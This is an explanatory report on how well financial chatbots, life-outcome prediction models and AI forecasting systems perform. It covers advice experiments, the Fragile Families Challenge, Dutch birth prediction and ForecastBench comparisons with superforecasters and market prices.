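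| Source of advice | Promoting the better fund | Promoting the worse fund | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% | 61% |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% | 63% |
| Ordinary person | 80.1% | 48.8% | 64% |
| Financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% | 60% |

Changing which fund the neutral chatbot was instructed to promote shifted the share of correct choices by 53 percentage points, but the average across the two instructions was close to the result without advice. The researchers had in effect chosen at random which fund each adviser would promote, so the recommendation by itself contained no information about which fund was better. Its effect on people's choices was an example of spurious influence, a change in decisions caused by advice that carries no information about the outcome.

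Based on these figures, if people always responded as they did here, a chatbot that promoted the better fund less than about 55% of the time would leave them worse off than having no advice. GPT-5 mini could easily have exceeded that rate. When Greubel and colleagues asked it to identify the better fund without telling it which to promote, it was right 99% of the time.

Bad advice misled people even when most could choose correctly without it. Among those for whom fund B was better, 88% chose it without advice, but only 48% did when the neutral chatbot promoted fund A. Among those for whom fund A was better, only 28% chose it without advice, perhaps because they looked mainly at the percentage fee. This rose to 74% when the neutral chatbot promoted fund A.

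The chatbots influenced people more than the ordinary human advisers did. The comparison with professional advisers is less certain, since only 200 participants received professional advice. GPT-5 mini rated the conversations for persuasiveness, and these ratings accounted for most of the difference between AI and human advice. But it was rating its own messages against human ones, so the ratings may have been biased toward its own style.

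### Planning advice and market forecasts

The fund experiment also shows that financial advice can be valuable without predicting the market. Fees, diversification and emergency savings all matter whichever asset rises next. A chatbot can give good advice about these parts of financial planning even if its market forecasts are worthless.

A user can check advice about fees with a calculator. If two funds hold the same shares and return 5% a year before fees, £10,000 grows over 30 years to about £42,000 with a 0.1% fee and about £32,400 with a 1% fee. The cheaper fund would still do better if the return were 2% or 8%.

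Diversification reduces risk in a similarly predictable way. For n shares held in equal amounts, each with volatility σ and with a correlation of ρ between any two, the portfolio's volatility is

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n)

If each share has a volatility of 40% and the correlation between any two is 0.25, an equally weighted portfolio of five shares has a volatility of 25%, and one of twenty has 21%. With a very large number of shares, the volatility is about 20%. If the investor can't tell which shares will do better, spreading the money lowers the risk without lowering the expected return.

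Planning still depends on some assumptions about the future. Advice to hold shares for retirement is usually based on the expectation that they will earn more on average than bonds over several decades, but the user doesn't need to know what will happen next month.

Duraj, Grunow and colleagues (2025) interviewed investors and non-investors in Germany and surveyed more than 7,000 people. They found a widespread belief that investing means picking safe shares, avoiding bad ones and timing the market. Someone with that belief may ask a chatbot for a forecast when a plan would be more useful.

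To study the planning advice that ordinary questions produce, Choukhmane and colleagues asked 1,000 American adults to describe their finances to a chatbot and request advice on spending and investing. They then simulated 1,000 people who followed GPT-5.2's advice every year from age 22. For each year, they took a question written by a participant of similar age, income and employment status and replaced the personal details with the simulated person's. Another model turned the answer into amounts to spend, save and invest. Random events such as job losses and market falls then determined the next year's finances.

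Following the advice led to several improvements in the simulation. In every age group surveyed, more than 20% of people had less than $10,000 in savings and investments, but almost everyone in the simulation had more than $10,000 by age 30. Nearly everyone in the simulation also owned shares, mostly through diversified funds, compared with two-thirds of the people surveyed. About 84% of the AI's answers discussed keeping accessible savings, although only 6% of people had mentioned them.

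Other parts of the advice were poor. When people in the simulation lost their jobs, their income fell by about half, and the chatbot's advice cut their spending by a similar proportion even when they had plenty of savings, although an emergency fund is meant to prevent such cuts. The chatbot also relied on rules of thumb. Almost all the retirement withdrawals it recommended were at or below 4% of the person's assets. It encouraged so much saving that, in a standard economic model, the advice would make sense only for someone who valued spending next year about 3% more than the same spending this year.

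The chatbot seldom told people to rebalance, which means returning a portfolio to its intended mix after prices change. If someone holds 60% in stocks and 40% in bonds, and the stocks rise by 50%, stocks become 69% of the portfolio. The chatbot mostly advised people on where to put new savings and left their existing savings as they were. When the researchers wrote a detailed prompt with all the relevant financial information, the advice on spending and saving improved, but the chatbot still didn't recommend rebalancing.

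Choukhmane and colleagues simulated what would happen if people followed the advice, which they distinguish from the effect of receiving it. A single round of advice would raise the proportion of people owning shares by only about 5 to 10 percentage points. The larger benefits depend on asking the chatbot every year and following its recommendations, which few people are likely to manage. The researchers also designed the simulated market so that individual shares could not improve on a mix of bonds and a diversified fund. This assumption is reasonable for most investors, but it means the simulation could not test whether the chatbot was good at picking shares.

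### Too much risk or too much caution

In *Biased echoes*, Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann (2025) asked ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini how to invest $10,000 for investors with each combination of three ages and three attitudes to risk. They repeated each request ten times, for 270 requests in all. Compared with a cheap global share fund, the recommended portfolios put more money into US companies and particular industries, followed recent trends more closely, relied more on actively managed investments and had higher fees. Changing the prompts to counter these biases only partly helped.

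These results may not apply to current chatbots, because the version of ChatGPT tested was 3.5. The prompt also asked for a table of investments with their ticker symbols, which may have encouraged the models to name individual shares. The comparison fund charges 0.07% a year, so almost any other portfolio would look expensive beside it. Still, the results are consistent with the concentrated portfolios that newer chatbots produced when researchers asked them to beat the market.

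In King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026), 190 professional advisers and nine language models chose among seven portfolios for the same ten fictional wealthy clients. Most of the models recommended safer portfolios than the advisers did and responded less to differences between clients. An investment of £100,000 would grow to an estimated £189,100 over 20 years under the most cautious model's recommendations, compared with £230,700 under the advisers' average recommendation. The extra caution did little to reduce long-term volatility.

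That 18% shortfall comes from the most cautious of the models tested. Some newer models took more risk than the human advisers, and one version of GPT-5.2 recommended much the same mix of portfolios as they did. A typical adviser's fee of 1% a year would reduce the client's final amount under human advice to £190,300, and with a fee above 1.03%, even the most cautious model would leave the client with more money. The estimates assume that clients follow the advice for 20 years and pay nothing for the AI.

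### How a worthless forecast costs money

Trading costs are the most direct loss. Someone who replaces a whole portfolio every month and pays 0.1% on each sale and purchase spends about 2.4% of the portfolio's value a year, or £240 on £10,000. Tests of AI trading strategies on simulated portfolios have measured how quickly such costs reduce profits. These tests only suggest that private chatbot users lose money this way, because those users may trade much less often.

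Concentrating a portfolio adds risk without adding expected return, unless the forecasts behind it are good. Researchers have measured concentration in the portfolios that chatbots recommend, but they have not shown how many people buy those portfolios or whether the buyers already hold most of their savings in diversified funds.

A forecast can also lead people to sell before a rise or buy before a fall. In long simulations, AI systems that decided when to own a share often did worse than simply holding it. The loss to private investors from bad timing is again an inference, plausible because expectations affect when people trade. But a worthless forecast will sometimes help by luck, when it leads someone to sell just before a fall.

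The cost of AI advice displacing other financial advice is the least certain. A person who spends an evening discussing next month's share prices with a chatbot may never ask about an expensive loan or an employer's pension contributions. But a chatbot that replaces an adviser charging 1% a year might save its user money. None of the studies described here traced a chatbot's advice to gains or losses in a private user's account.

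### Whether warnings help

In January 2024, the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which oversees futures and other derivatives, published an advisory warning investors that AI cannot predict the future or sudden market changes. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk found that errors in chatbots' stock analysis could carry over from one step to the next, and that some recommendations relied on outdated or invented information.

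In the Bayreuth study, telling people that the bank could profit from their choice did not noticeably weaken its chatbot's influence. The disclosure could still have raised correct choices by up to about 9 percentage points when the chatbot promoted the worse fund. It was also vague, because it did not tell participants which fund would earn the bank its bonus, and some may have trusted a bank's chatbot more than an unnamed one. Greubel and colleagues cite a shopping study by Salvi and colleagues (2026) in which explicit labels on sponsored products did not significantly reduce a chatbot's influence either.

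Both disclosures concerned the adviser's motives, whereas a warning about worthless forecasts has to convey that even an honest adviser cannot predict the outcome. The closest test is *Beliefs About the Stock Market and Investment Choices* (2026), a field experiment with customers of an online bank. The researchers told half of them that the market's past returns had barely predicted its next ones. This changed their beliefs for a long time. Among customers who had expected falls to be followed by rises, those who received the information bought significantly less equity during the Covid-19 crash months later.

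The experiment used real account records, so it shows that a short factual message can change how people invest. It did not involve AI, and people may respond differently when a chatbot has just given them a persuasive argument about a particular share. The message also did not necessarily make anyone richer. Share prices rebounded strongly later in 2020, so customers who bought less during the crash probably missed some gains, although they could not have reliably predicted the rebound.

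## Predicting how individual lives turn out

Traders remove most of the predictable changes in share prices and exchange rates by acting on them. School grades aren't subject to this process, so if something about nine-year-olds predicts their grades at 15, the pattern can last for years. But forecasts of individual lives have been weak, even when researchers knew far more about each person than most people would tell a chatbot.

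### The Fragile Families Challenge

In 2017, a group of social scientists invited other researchers to compete in the Fragile Families Challenge by predicting what had happened to several thousand American families. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) report the results in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*.

The data came from a study of children born in large US cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Researchers had interviewed the parents at the child's birth and again when the child was 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. Over the years they added interviews with teachers and the children, vocabulary and reading tests, and home visits. The competitors received 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering birth to age nine. About 73% of the entries were empty, partly because many questions did not apply to every family.

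The task was to predict six outcomes at age 15. The first two were the child's average grades and "grit", a self-reported measure of perseverance. The next two were the household's material hardship, such as going hungry or losing the electricity supply, and eviction for not paying the rent or mortgage. The last two were whether the child's main carer had been laid off and whether the carer had taken part in job training.

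Competitors could use these outcomes for half of the families to build their models. The organisers used another eighth for a public leaderboard and kept the outcomes for the remaining three-eighths secret until the end. Having half of the outcomes made the task easier than a real forecast, because someone predicting a nine-year-old's future can't know how other children who are nine now will turn out six years later.

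In all, 160 teams submitted valid predictions, and many used machine learning. The organisers scored them with R-squared, calculated only on the secret families:

held-out R² = 1 − Σ(actual − predicted)² ÷ Σ(actual − average in the training data)²

A score of 0 again means the predictions were no better than always predicting the average. Testing on secret families matters because a flexible model can memorise the families it has seen. Some submissions scored close to 1 on the training families and close to 0 on the secret ones.

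NICHD (2024), the US child-health institute that helped fund the study, reports best scores of 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades, 0.06 for grit, 0.05 for eviction, 0.05 for job training and 0.03 for layoffs. These figures are slightly too high because the best of 160 submissions was chosen using the same families that were used to score them.

Salganik and colleagues also built a benchmark with only four variables. Three described the mother when the child was born (race or ethnicity, education and marital status), and the fourth was the outcome itself, or something close to it, at age nine. The best submissions were only somewhat better than this benchmark. *The InterModel Vigorish* (Domingue, Rahal and colleagues, 2025) gives the exact figures for the three yes-or-no outcomes. R-squared for these outcomes equals the Brier skill score with the average rate as the baseline.

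| Outcome | Share of families | Four-variable benchmark | Best submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layoff | 21% | 0.009 | 0.028 |
| Job training | 23% | 0.049 | 0.050 |
| Eviction | 6% | 0.014 | 0.044 |

Domingue and colleagues express these gains as profits from betting. They imagine a bookmaker who offers a gambler odds that would be fair given the benchmark's accuracy, but who secretly has the better model. The bookmaker's expected profit per dollar staked is about 1 cent for layoffs, half a cent for evictions and practically nothing for job training. A casino's expected profit at blackjack is also about 1 cent per dollar.

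### What an R-squared of 0.05 means for one person

Suppose exam scores follow a bell curve with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 10. Someone who knows nothing about a particular student can be 80% confident that the score will be between 47.2 and 72.8. A model with an R-squared of 0.05 removes 5% of the squared error, but this reduces the typical error by only 2.5%, because √0.95 ≈ 0.975. If the model predicts 62 for this student, the 80% range is 49.5 to 74.5. The range has moved up by about two points and narrowed from 25.6 points to 25.0.

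The model is also poor at ranking people. Of two students chosen at random, the one with the higher forecast does better about 57% of the time.

When an event is rare, even people who will experience it are usually given a low probability. If 6% of families are evicted and a calibrated model has an R-squared of 0.05, its average forecast is 11% for the families who are later evicted and just under 6% for the others. A parent who heard "11%" would reasonably conclude that eviction was unlikely.

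The best result for grades was nearly four times as high, at 0.19, but still left a lot of uncertainty. On a scale from 1 to 4, always predicting the average grade gave a typical error of 0.65 points. The best model reduced this to about 0.59.

### What 160 teams can show that one cannot

Because 160 teams worked on the same task and none did well, a poor choice of variables or method is a much less plausible explanation for the R-squared of 0.05 for eviction than it would be if a single team had reported it. The secret data also guard against overestimating predictability, because a team can't raise its score by trying many models and reporting the one that happened to fit.

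The predictions are further evidence that the poor accuracy came from the task. For every outcome, the two most different submissions were closer to each other than the best submission was to the truth. Combining submissions should have helped if different teams had found different useful patterns, but it did not help much. The teams also made their largest errors on the same families, mostly those with unusual outcomes, such as very high or very low grades.

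However, the 160 teams all used the same data, and many used similar methods, so their results are not independent tests of whether lives are predictable. If the survey left out something important, every team missed it. The Challenge is strong evidence about what researchers could predict from this survey in 2017, but other data, outcomes or periods need separate tests.

### Where the errors came from

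To find out what the models had missed, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*. They focused on grades and chose many of the children because they had done much better or worse than the best model predicted. The main interviewer did not know whether a child had done better or worse than predicted.

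They divide the expected error of any forecast into two parts:

expected squared error = variation among people with identical data + squared error in estimating the average for those people

Lundberg and colleagues call the variation in outcomes among people with identical data "irreducible error", because no method can remove it without different data. This is broader than irreducible uncertainty, since a better survey could have collected some of the missing information before the forecast was made.

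Some of the variation came from events after age nine. One girl, whom the researchers call Bella, had a happy childhood with two employed parents. Then her father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and Bella began to struggle at school. A boy called Charles had a smaller setback. He attended an online school and usually worked upstairs, where his parents could watch him, but during the term the survey covered, he worked in the basement and played video games. His grade average was 1.75, compared with a forecast of 3.15. His mother then banned him from the basement, and his grades recovered.

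The survey had not recorded other circumstances that existed before age nine. When Lola's mother was involved in illegal activities, an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school each morning, and her grandparents' address gave her access to a better school. Her grade average was 3.75, against a forecast of 3.04. The survey had also measured some things too crudely. At age nine, Hennessey had told the interviewers that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest answer available. In fact they fought physically, and her mother sometimes threw her out of the house. Her grade average was 1.25, against a forecast of 2.71.

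Asking more questions might have caught some of this, but it would increase the other part of the error, learning error, unless the number of families also grew. A model has to estimate the average outcome for each combination of answers from a limited number of families. Even if an expert cut the 12,942 variables to 1,000 and allowed only pairs of them to interact, the model would have 500,500 quantities to estimate from at most 2,121 training families. Adding families without adding questions would reduce the learning error but provide no information about Lola's neighbour.

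The interviews can't show how much each source contributed. People can also easily find a cause once they know the result. A father's death is a convincing explanation for Bella's grades, but some children lose a parent and still do well. Lundberg and colleagues found no small set of extra questions that they thought would have made the forecasts much better, and this may be the more useful finding.

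### Richer data and newer methods

The Challenge used a fairly small survey and the methods of 2017. Two large studies from autumn 2026 partly test whether these limitations affected its results.

In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) studied the same families again with much more computing power and better-prepared data. They predicted 484 outcomes at age 15 and trained up to 15,160 models for each. The median R-squared was 0.03, and for 31% of outcomes the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. On the outcomes both studies covered, the chosen models did about as well as the winners of the Challenge.

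Some outcomes were much more predictable, but mostly for simple reasons. The table compares the chosen model with a benchmark that used only one variable, which a computer picked.

| Outcome at age 15 | One-variable benchmark | Chosen model |
|---|---|---|
| Carer married to the child's other biological parent | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Height | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| Body mass index | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Household income | 0.53 | 0.53 |

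Machine learning predicted height better than a benchmark that used only the child's sex. But when Cantrell and colleagues added height at age nine to the benchmark, this two-variable model matched machine learning's score of 0.62. Across all 484 outcomes, the median gain over a one-variable model was 0.01. The machine-learning models were accurate mainly for outcomes that change little over time, where a user hardly needs them.

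This study used methods similar to those in the Challenge, so newer ones might do better. Cantrell and colleagues mention models that are trained on many other tables of data before being applied to the survey. Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) take a related approach in *LifeSentence*. They write each life event as a sentence and train a language model with 24 billion parameters on the result. The model's general knowledge is meant to make up for the small number of people in a survey. That could reduce the learning error, but it would not let the model predict the death of Bella's father.

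*Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that tested both larger datasets and newer methods. In it, 147 researchers predicted which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some used a survey with known outcomes for 1,382 people, and others used government registers of the work, income, education, housing and family networks of about six million people.

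The organisers scored predictions with F1, which combines precision (the share of predicted births that happened) with recall (the share of births that the model predicted):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The best register model, a conventional one built from decision trees, had a precision of 55% and a recall of 64%, for an F1 of 0.59. A language model trained on life histories and another neural network designed for sequences of events each scored 0.57. Accuracy improved very little with data on more than about 100,000 people, so the amount of data was not the main obstacle.

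These F1 scores cannot be converted into R-squared, but they show predictive value, since only 15% of the people in the registers had a child. Sivak and colleagues report that the best model scored three times as high as a simple demographic baseline, which scored 0.19. This comparison is too generous to the model, because the baseline predicted a birth only when the probability exceeded 50%, while several teams adjusted their cut-offs to get the highest F1. Predicting that everybody would have a child scores 0.26, which is already higher than the baseline.

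The best survey model did better, with an F1 of 0.76, although it was tested on only 395 people and births were more common among them. Much of its advantage came from survey answers about whether people intended to have a child. A model that used only the answers to that question scored 0.64, and most submissions did not beat it. Someone who asks an AI system whether they will have a child in the next three years therefore already knows the most useful predictor, which is whether they intend to.

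Sivak and colleagues also estimated how much chance limits these forecasts. They simulated people whose age, relationship and intentions were known exactly, and left conception, miscarriage and contraceptive failure to chance. The best possible F1 was between 0.86 and 0.96, depending on the data and on how many births result from failed contraception. The real models scored well below this range, so better information might still help. But chance in other parts of life, such as meeting a partner or losing a job, would lower the best possible score.

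Evidence from other outcomes is mixed. In *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans*, the best of several machine-learning models predicted how long people lived with an R-squared of only 0.013. *Large language models predict cognition and education* reports that models which read essays by people born in Britain in 1958 predicted their cognitive ability and education about as well as genetic data or expert assessments, or better. Essays may well contain information that survey questions miss. But a forecast can outperform genetic data or experts and still leave a wide range of possible outcomes for one person.

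Predictions over shorter periods should also be easier. Cantrell and colleagues point out that social services often look only weeks or months ahead, which leaves less time for unexpected events. But those services have to apply patterns from past years to new cases, and the patterns may have changed.

### Helping a group and judging an individual

A forecast that is almost useless to one family can still be useful to an organisation that deals with thousands. Suppose that 60 out of 1,000 families will face eviction and a charity can afford to help 100. If it chooses at random, it will reach about six of the 60. With a calibrated forecast that has an R-squared of 0.05, it could reach as many as 22. In that best case, the forecast gives each of the 100 selected families a 22% risk and each of the others a risk of about 4%.

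The charity would reach more than three times as many of the families that need it, though it would also spend some money on the 78 of the 100 that would have kept their homes anyway. If a landlord used the same forecast to turn away tenants, 78 families would be refused a home because of evictions that were never going to happen. The forecast is equally accurate in both cases, but the landlord treats a 22% risk as if each family were certain to be evicted.

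Averages are also much easier to predict than individuals. In the exam example, a student with a forecast of 62 could easily score from 43 to 81. The average score of 1,000 such students would probably be within 0.6 points of 62, if the model was right about the group. A school could use the forecasts to plan how many extra teachers to hire, but not to predict which student would fail.

The organisation still needs to compare the model with what it could use instead. On the same favourable assumption, the Challenge's four-variable benchmark would find up to 14 of the 60 families and the best submission up to 21. The extra seven might justify a complex model for a large city but not for a small charity. The relevant baseline can also be human judgement. Lundberg and colleagues cite an estimate that replacing judges' bail decisions with a machine-learning model could reduce the number of people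 held before trial by 40% without increasing crime.

Lundberg and colleagues argue that decision-makers should care less about a prediction's accuracy than about whether acting on it improves people's lives. A charity might use predictions to decide which families get small grants to prevent eviction. The families most likely to be evicted may owe so much that a grant would not save their homes, while the same grant could be enough for a family at lower risk. To find out which families benefit, the charity would have to test the grants, for example by giving them to a random selection of families and comparing how many families at each level of risk kept their homes with and without one.

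## AI forecasters measured against market prices

AI systems forecast many questions about politics, conflict, technology and business far better than chance. Much of the evidence comes from a benchmark called ForecastBench, where several systems now do about as well as superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records). Half of its questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms, so researchers can also test whether an AI forecast improves on a probability that anyone can look up.

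### Questions that nobody can answer yet

To guard against look-ahead bias, *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) includes only questions about events that have not yet happened. Every two weeks the organisers release new questions, and AI developers have 24 hours to submit forecasts. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) describes rounds of 500 questions, split evenly between two types.

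Market questions, such as whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030, come from platforms like Polymarket, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 costs 30 cents, the price implies a probability of about 30%. Some platforms instead combine their users' forecasts into a single probability, which ForecastBench treats like a price.

Software generates the other half, called dataset questions, from regularly updated data. For example, a question might be whether the Philippines will have more riots than usual over a certain month, or whether a swimmer will still hold a world record. The dates in these questions range from a week to ten years ahead.

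In the main competition, forecasters also see a reference figure for each question, usually fixed ten days before forecasts are due. For a market question, this figure is the market price.

In July 2024, 39 superforecasters and 500 members of the public answered samples of the same 200 questions. The superforecasters' median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.096, where lower is better. The public scored 0.121 and the best AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122.

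### Have AI systems caught up with superforecasters?

Two years later, the gap had almost closed, according to *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, a July 2026 post by the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark. The leading system came from the company Cassi AI, with systems from xAI and Google DeepMind close behind. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which often require judgement about one-off events.

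The institute tested whether each AI system was as accurate as the superforecasters. The p-value for Cassi was 0.41, meaning that if the two were equally accurate, luck would produce a gap at least this large 41% of the time. The p-values for the other systems were between 0.14 and 0.16. The institute describes these results as more consistent with parity than with AI superiority, but they don't prove equality, because a test can easily miss a small difference.

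The comparison is also indirect, because the newest AI systems and the superforecasters answered different questions. The institute adjusts each score for question difficulty, but acknowledges that this extrapolation becomes less reliable as the human forecasts age.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute compared improving AI systems with a single set of human forecasts from 2024. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, adds that the forecasters worked "largely alone" and hardly updated their answers, although their usual method depends on discussion and updating. The first objection is strong, but the second is somewhat overstated because Karger and colleagues let the superforecasters see and discuss one another's forecasts about halfway through a nine-day exercise.

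The institute announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 but does not appear to have published any results by early December. Alexander (2026) talked to people at the institute and still cited the July post in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* on 19 November.

A tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus avoids comparing AI systems with old human forecasts. Ten professional forecasters answer some of the same questions as the AI systems at about the same time, and the organisers hide the professionals' forecasts so the AI systems can't copy them. The organisers then compare the professionals' combined forecast with the combined forecast of the ten best AI systems. The score is zero if the two teams did equally well and negative if the professionals did better.

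The AI team scored −20.0 against the professionals in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 for the summer. Neither 2026 gap was statistically significant, although the spring result, from 99 questions, was also compatible with a human lead of almost five points. Nine of the ten professionals beat every individual AI system in the spring, and four did so in the summer.

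These tournaments cover events at most a few months ahead. For such questions, they are better evidence of parity than ForecastBench, and they make it hard to argue that the AI systems looked good only because they were compared with an outdated human record.

### What copying the price is worth

An AI system can do well on market questions by repeating the price in its prompt. Bastani and colleagues found in October 2025 that GPT-4.5, then the best AI model on the leaderboard, had submitted exactly the price it was shown on 26 of 122 questions. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices.

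Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked out how many points this strategy earns. Dominus is a pseudonym, but the analysis uses the benchmark's public data and scoring code, and the main scores follow from the figures in the post. ForecastBench reports accuracy as a Brier Index:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

Always forecasting 50% earns 50 points, and perfect forecasts earn 100. To adjust for difficulty on market questions, the benchmark subtracts the market price's squared error from the forecaster's. It then adds the price's average squared error across all market questions, which was 0.0769 in August 2026. A forecaster who always submitted the market price would therefore score 100 × (1 − √0.0769) = 72.3.

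However, that calculation uses the price on the day forecasts are due, while forecasters see the price from ten days earlier. Across 3,175 questions, the older price had a Brier score of 0.0843, compared with 0.0767 for the newer one. Copying the older price earns 70.9 points, a score Dominus calls the copier line.

| Forecast | Brier Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50 |
| ForecastBench's own AI runs, without the price | 51.5 |
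| ForecastBench's own AI runs, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copy of the price shown | 70.9 |
| Price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi's best entry | 76.6 |

The benchmark tested the same AI models with and without the market price. Seeing the price improved the models' scores in 29 of 30 runs, typically by about 16 points. On average, though, the models made the forecast worse when they adjusted the price, and they would have scored higher still by repeating it unchanged.

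Without the market price, the models did little better than always forecasting 50%. This result applies to simple set-ups, mostly without access to news, and some of the models date from 2024. It doesn't apply to systems that research each question, such as those that nearly matched the professionals in the Metaculus tournaments.

Brier Index scores from different dates are not comparable. The superforecasters' score on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts had not changed. The average error of market prices had risen as more questions resolved, and this lowered everyone's index.

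### Testing 527 forecasters at once

Dominus then tested whether each of 527 entries was more or less accurate than the market price on the due date. An entry is one AI set-up or group of human forecasters, and each had at least 50 resolved market questions. To estimate the effect of luck, Dominus drew 2,000 random samples from each entry's questions, allowing repeats, and recalculated its lead or deficit each time.

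After correction for the number of tests, 442 entries were significantly less accurate than the market price and none were significantly more accurate. Before the correction, two entries had seemed more accurate. Their average squared error was lower than the price's by 0.0220 for Cassi's entry of 10 May 2026 (p = 0.004) and by 0.0173 for the superforecasters' median (p = 0.017).

The correction is necessary because some forecasters will look good by luck when there are hundreds of tests. If all 527 entries were exactly as accurate as the price, a test with a 2.5% chance of wrongly declaring an entry better than the price would do so for about 13 of them on average. Most entries were clearly worse than the price, so Dominus estimates that only about 90 could plausibly have matched it. Among those 90, luck would produce about two apparent winners, which is the number Dominus found.

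Dominus used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in position k with a threshold:

threshold = (k ÷ number of tests) × 5%

The researcher finds the last p-value that is no higher than its threshold and accepts that result and all those before it. This keeps the expected share of false findings among the accepted results to 5%. With 527 tests, the threshold for the smallest p-value is about 0.000095, and Cassi's p-value was about 42 times that threshold. Cassi could have passed only if at least 42 other entries had produced similarly strong evidence of beating the price.

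An entry that fails this test may still have an advantage. Dominus argues that readers can fairly consider the two uncorrected results because others had singled out Cassi and the superforecasters before the analysis. This argument is weaker for Cassi than for the superforecasters, because the institute had highlighted Cassi for leading the benchmark, probably on many of the same questions. One lucky run could therefore explain both its lead and its low p-value.

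The superforecasters were a comparison group from the beginning, so they were not selected for their results. On 57 resolved market questions, their Brier score was 0.083, compared with 0.100 for the market price on the due date, a skill score of 0.17. With so few questions, the true advantage could be from almost nothing to about twice the estimate.

Dominus describes these 442 entries as less accurate than the price they were shown, but the test compared them with the newer price, which reflected up to ten more days of news. Copying the older price would have given an average squared error 0.0076 higher than the newer price's. With enough questions, a forecaster who did this could also have counted as significantly worse.

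On the leaderboard, 204 of the 273 entries (75%) did no better than copying the market price. Some of the other 69 may have been lucky, and systems with web access may have looked up a newer price. Dominus acknowledges that a forecast's closeness to the price does not show how the system produced it.

### How a less accurate forecast can improve the price

Losing to the price does not make a forecast useless to someone who already knows it. Suppose a user takes the average of the market price, p, and an AI forecast, q. The Brier score of that average is

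½ × (price's Brier score) + ½ × (AI's Brier score) − ¼ × average of (p − q)²

If the price scores 0.10, the AI scores 0.11 and they always differ by 20 percentage points, the average of the two forecasts scores 0.105 − 0.01 = 0.095. This is better than either one alone, because their errors partly cancel. Averaging the price with a system that copies it gives no improvement, because the two forecasts are the same.

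*AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system that searches the news and combines several forecasts of the same event. On questions from heavily traded prediction markets, the system was less accurate than the market, but its forecasts combined with the market's were more accurate than the market's alone. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) reports a similar gain for bets on which words company executives would use in calls with investors.

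The simpler AI models on ForecastBench seem to add very little. Vaticinus Research (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, used a statistical model to predict outcomes from the price alone and then from the price and an AI forecast together. The added information is the improvement in the average log probability of what actually happened:

added information = average log P(outcome, using price and AI) − average log P(outcome, using price)

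Across 25 rounds from 2024 to 2026, the average gain was 0.0012, which is like raising the probability of the actual outcome from 70% to about 70.1%. Newer models added no more than older ones. Individual superforecasters in the 2024 round had an average gain of 0.091, which is like moving from 70% to about 77%. More elaborate systems from outside teams seemed to add slightly more than the simple models, but that result depended heavily on one good round. Vaticinus develops forecasting systems itself.

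The comparison probably exaggerates the human advantage. Vaticinus appears to have used the older price, which scored 0.131 on the superforecasters' questions, compared with 0.087 for their median forecast. On nearly the same questions, Dominus reports a score of 0.100 for the price on the due date. Much of the superforecasters' lead over the older price may therefore have come from news that appeared during their nine-day exercise. Many of the AI models had no access to that news.

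Superforecasters sometimes seem to predict more accurately than current market prices. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports that they scored 0.086 on 16 US Senate races, compared with 0.101 for Polymarket prices from the day before the election (lower is better). One race was still undecided, but the superforecasters would have led either way. Sixteen results from the same night are weak evidence, because the same national swing can affect many of them.

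### From share prices to the weather

AI systems have a clearer advantage on dataset questions, which have no market price. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, compared several AI systems with a baseline that used no AI. The baseline repeated the market price on market questions and gave the historical base rate on dataset questions. Murphy's own system, which searches the web step by step and keeps a running summary of the evidence, beat the baseline by 4.5 Brier Index points on dataset questions, far more than luck would normally produce. Its 2.3-point lead on market questions could have been luck.

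Murphy used 400 past questions, so look-ahead bias is a risk. The system filtered out web pages published after the forecast date, but a later check still flagged 1.5% of the search results.

Some dataset questions are also much more predictable than others. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) lists the question templates for each source, and the table compares typical questions with Murphy's findings.

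| Source of data | Typical question | What Murphy found |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Finance | Will this share close higher on a later date? | No method beat chance |
| FRED, a database of economic statistics | Will this interest rate have risen? | Hard to predict |
| French weather stations | Will it be warmer than on the day of the forecast? | A statistical model helped |
| ACLED, a database of conflicts and protests | Will this country have more riots than usual? | Easy, because base rates were extreme |
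| Wikipedia | Will this swimmer still hold the record? | Easy, because base rates were extreme |

The questions about shares and temperatures have almost the same form, but temperatures tend to return to their seasonal average. Suppose that daily temperatures at one station follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4°C, and today is 4°C above the seasonal average. If that average stays the same, a day several weeks later has only about a 16% chance of being warmer than today. A forecaster who answers 16% can expect a Brier score of 0.13 without a weather forecast, compared with 0.25 for answering 50%. A high share price gives no similar reason to expect a fall, because share prices follow something close to a random walk.

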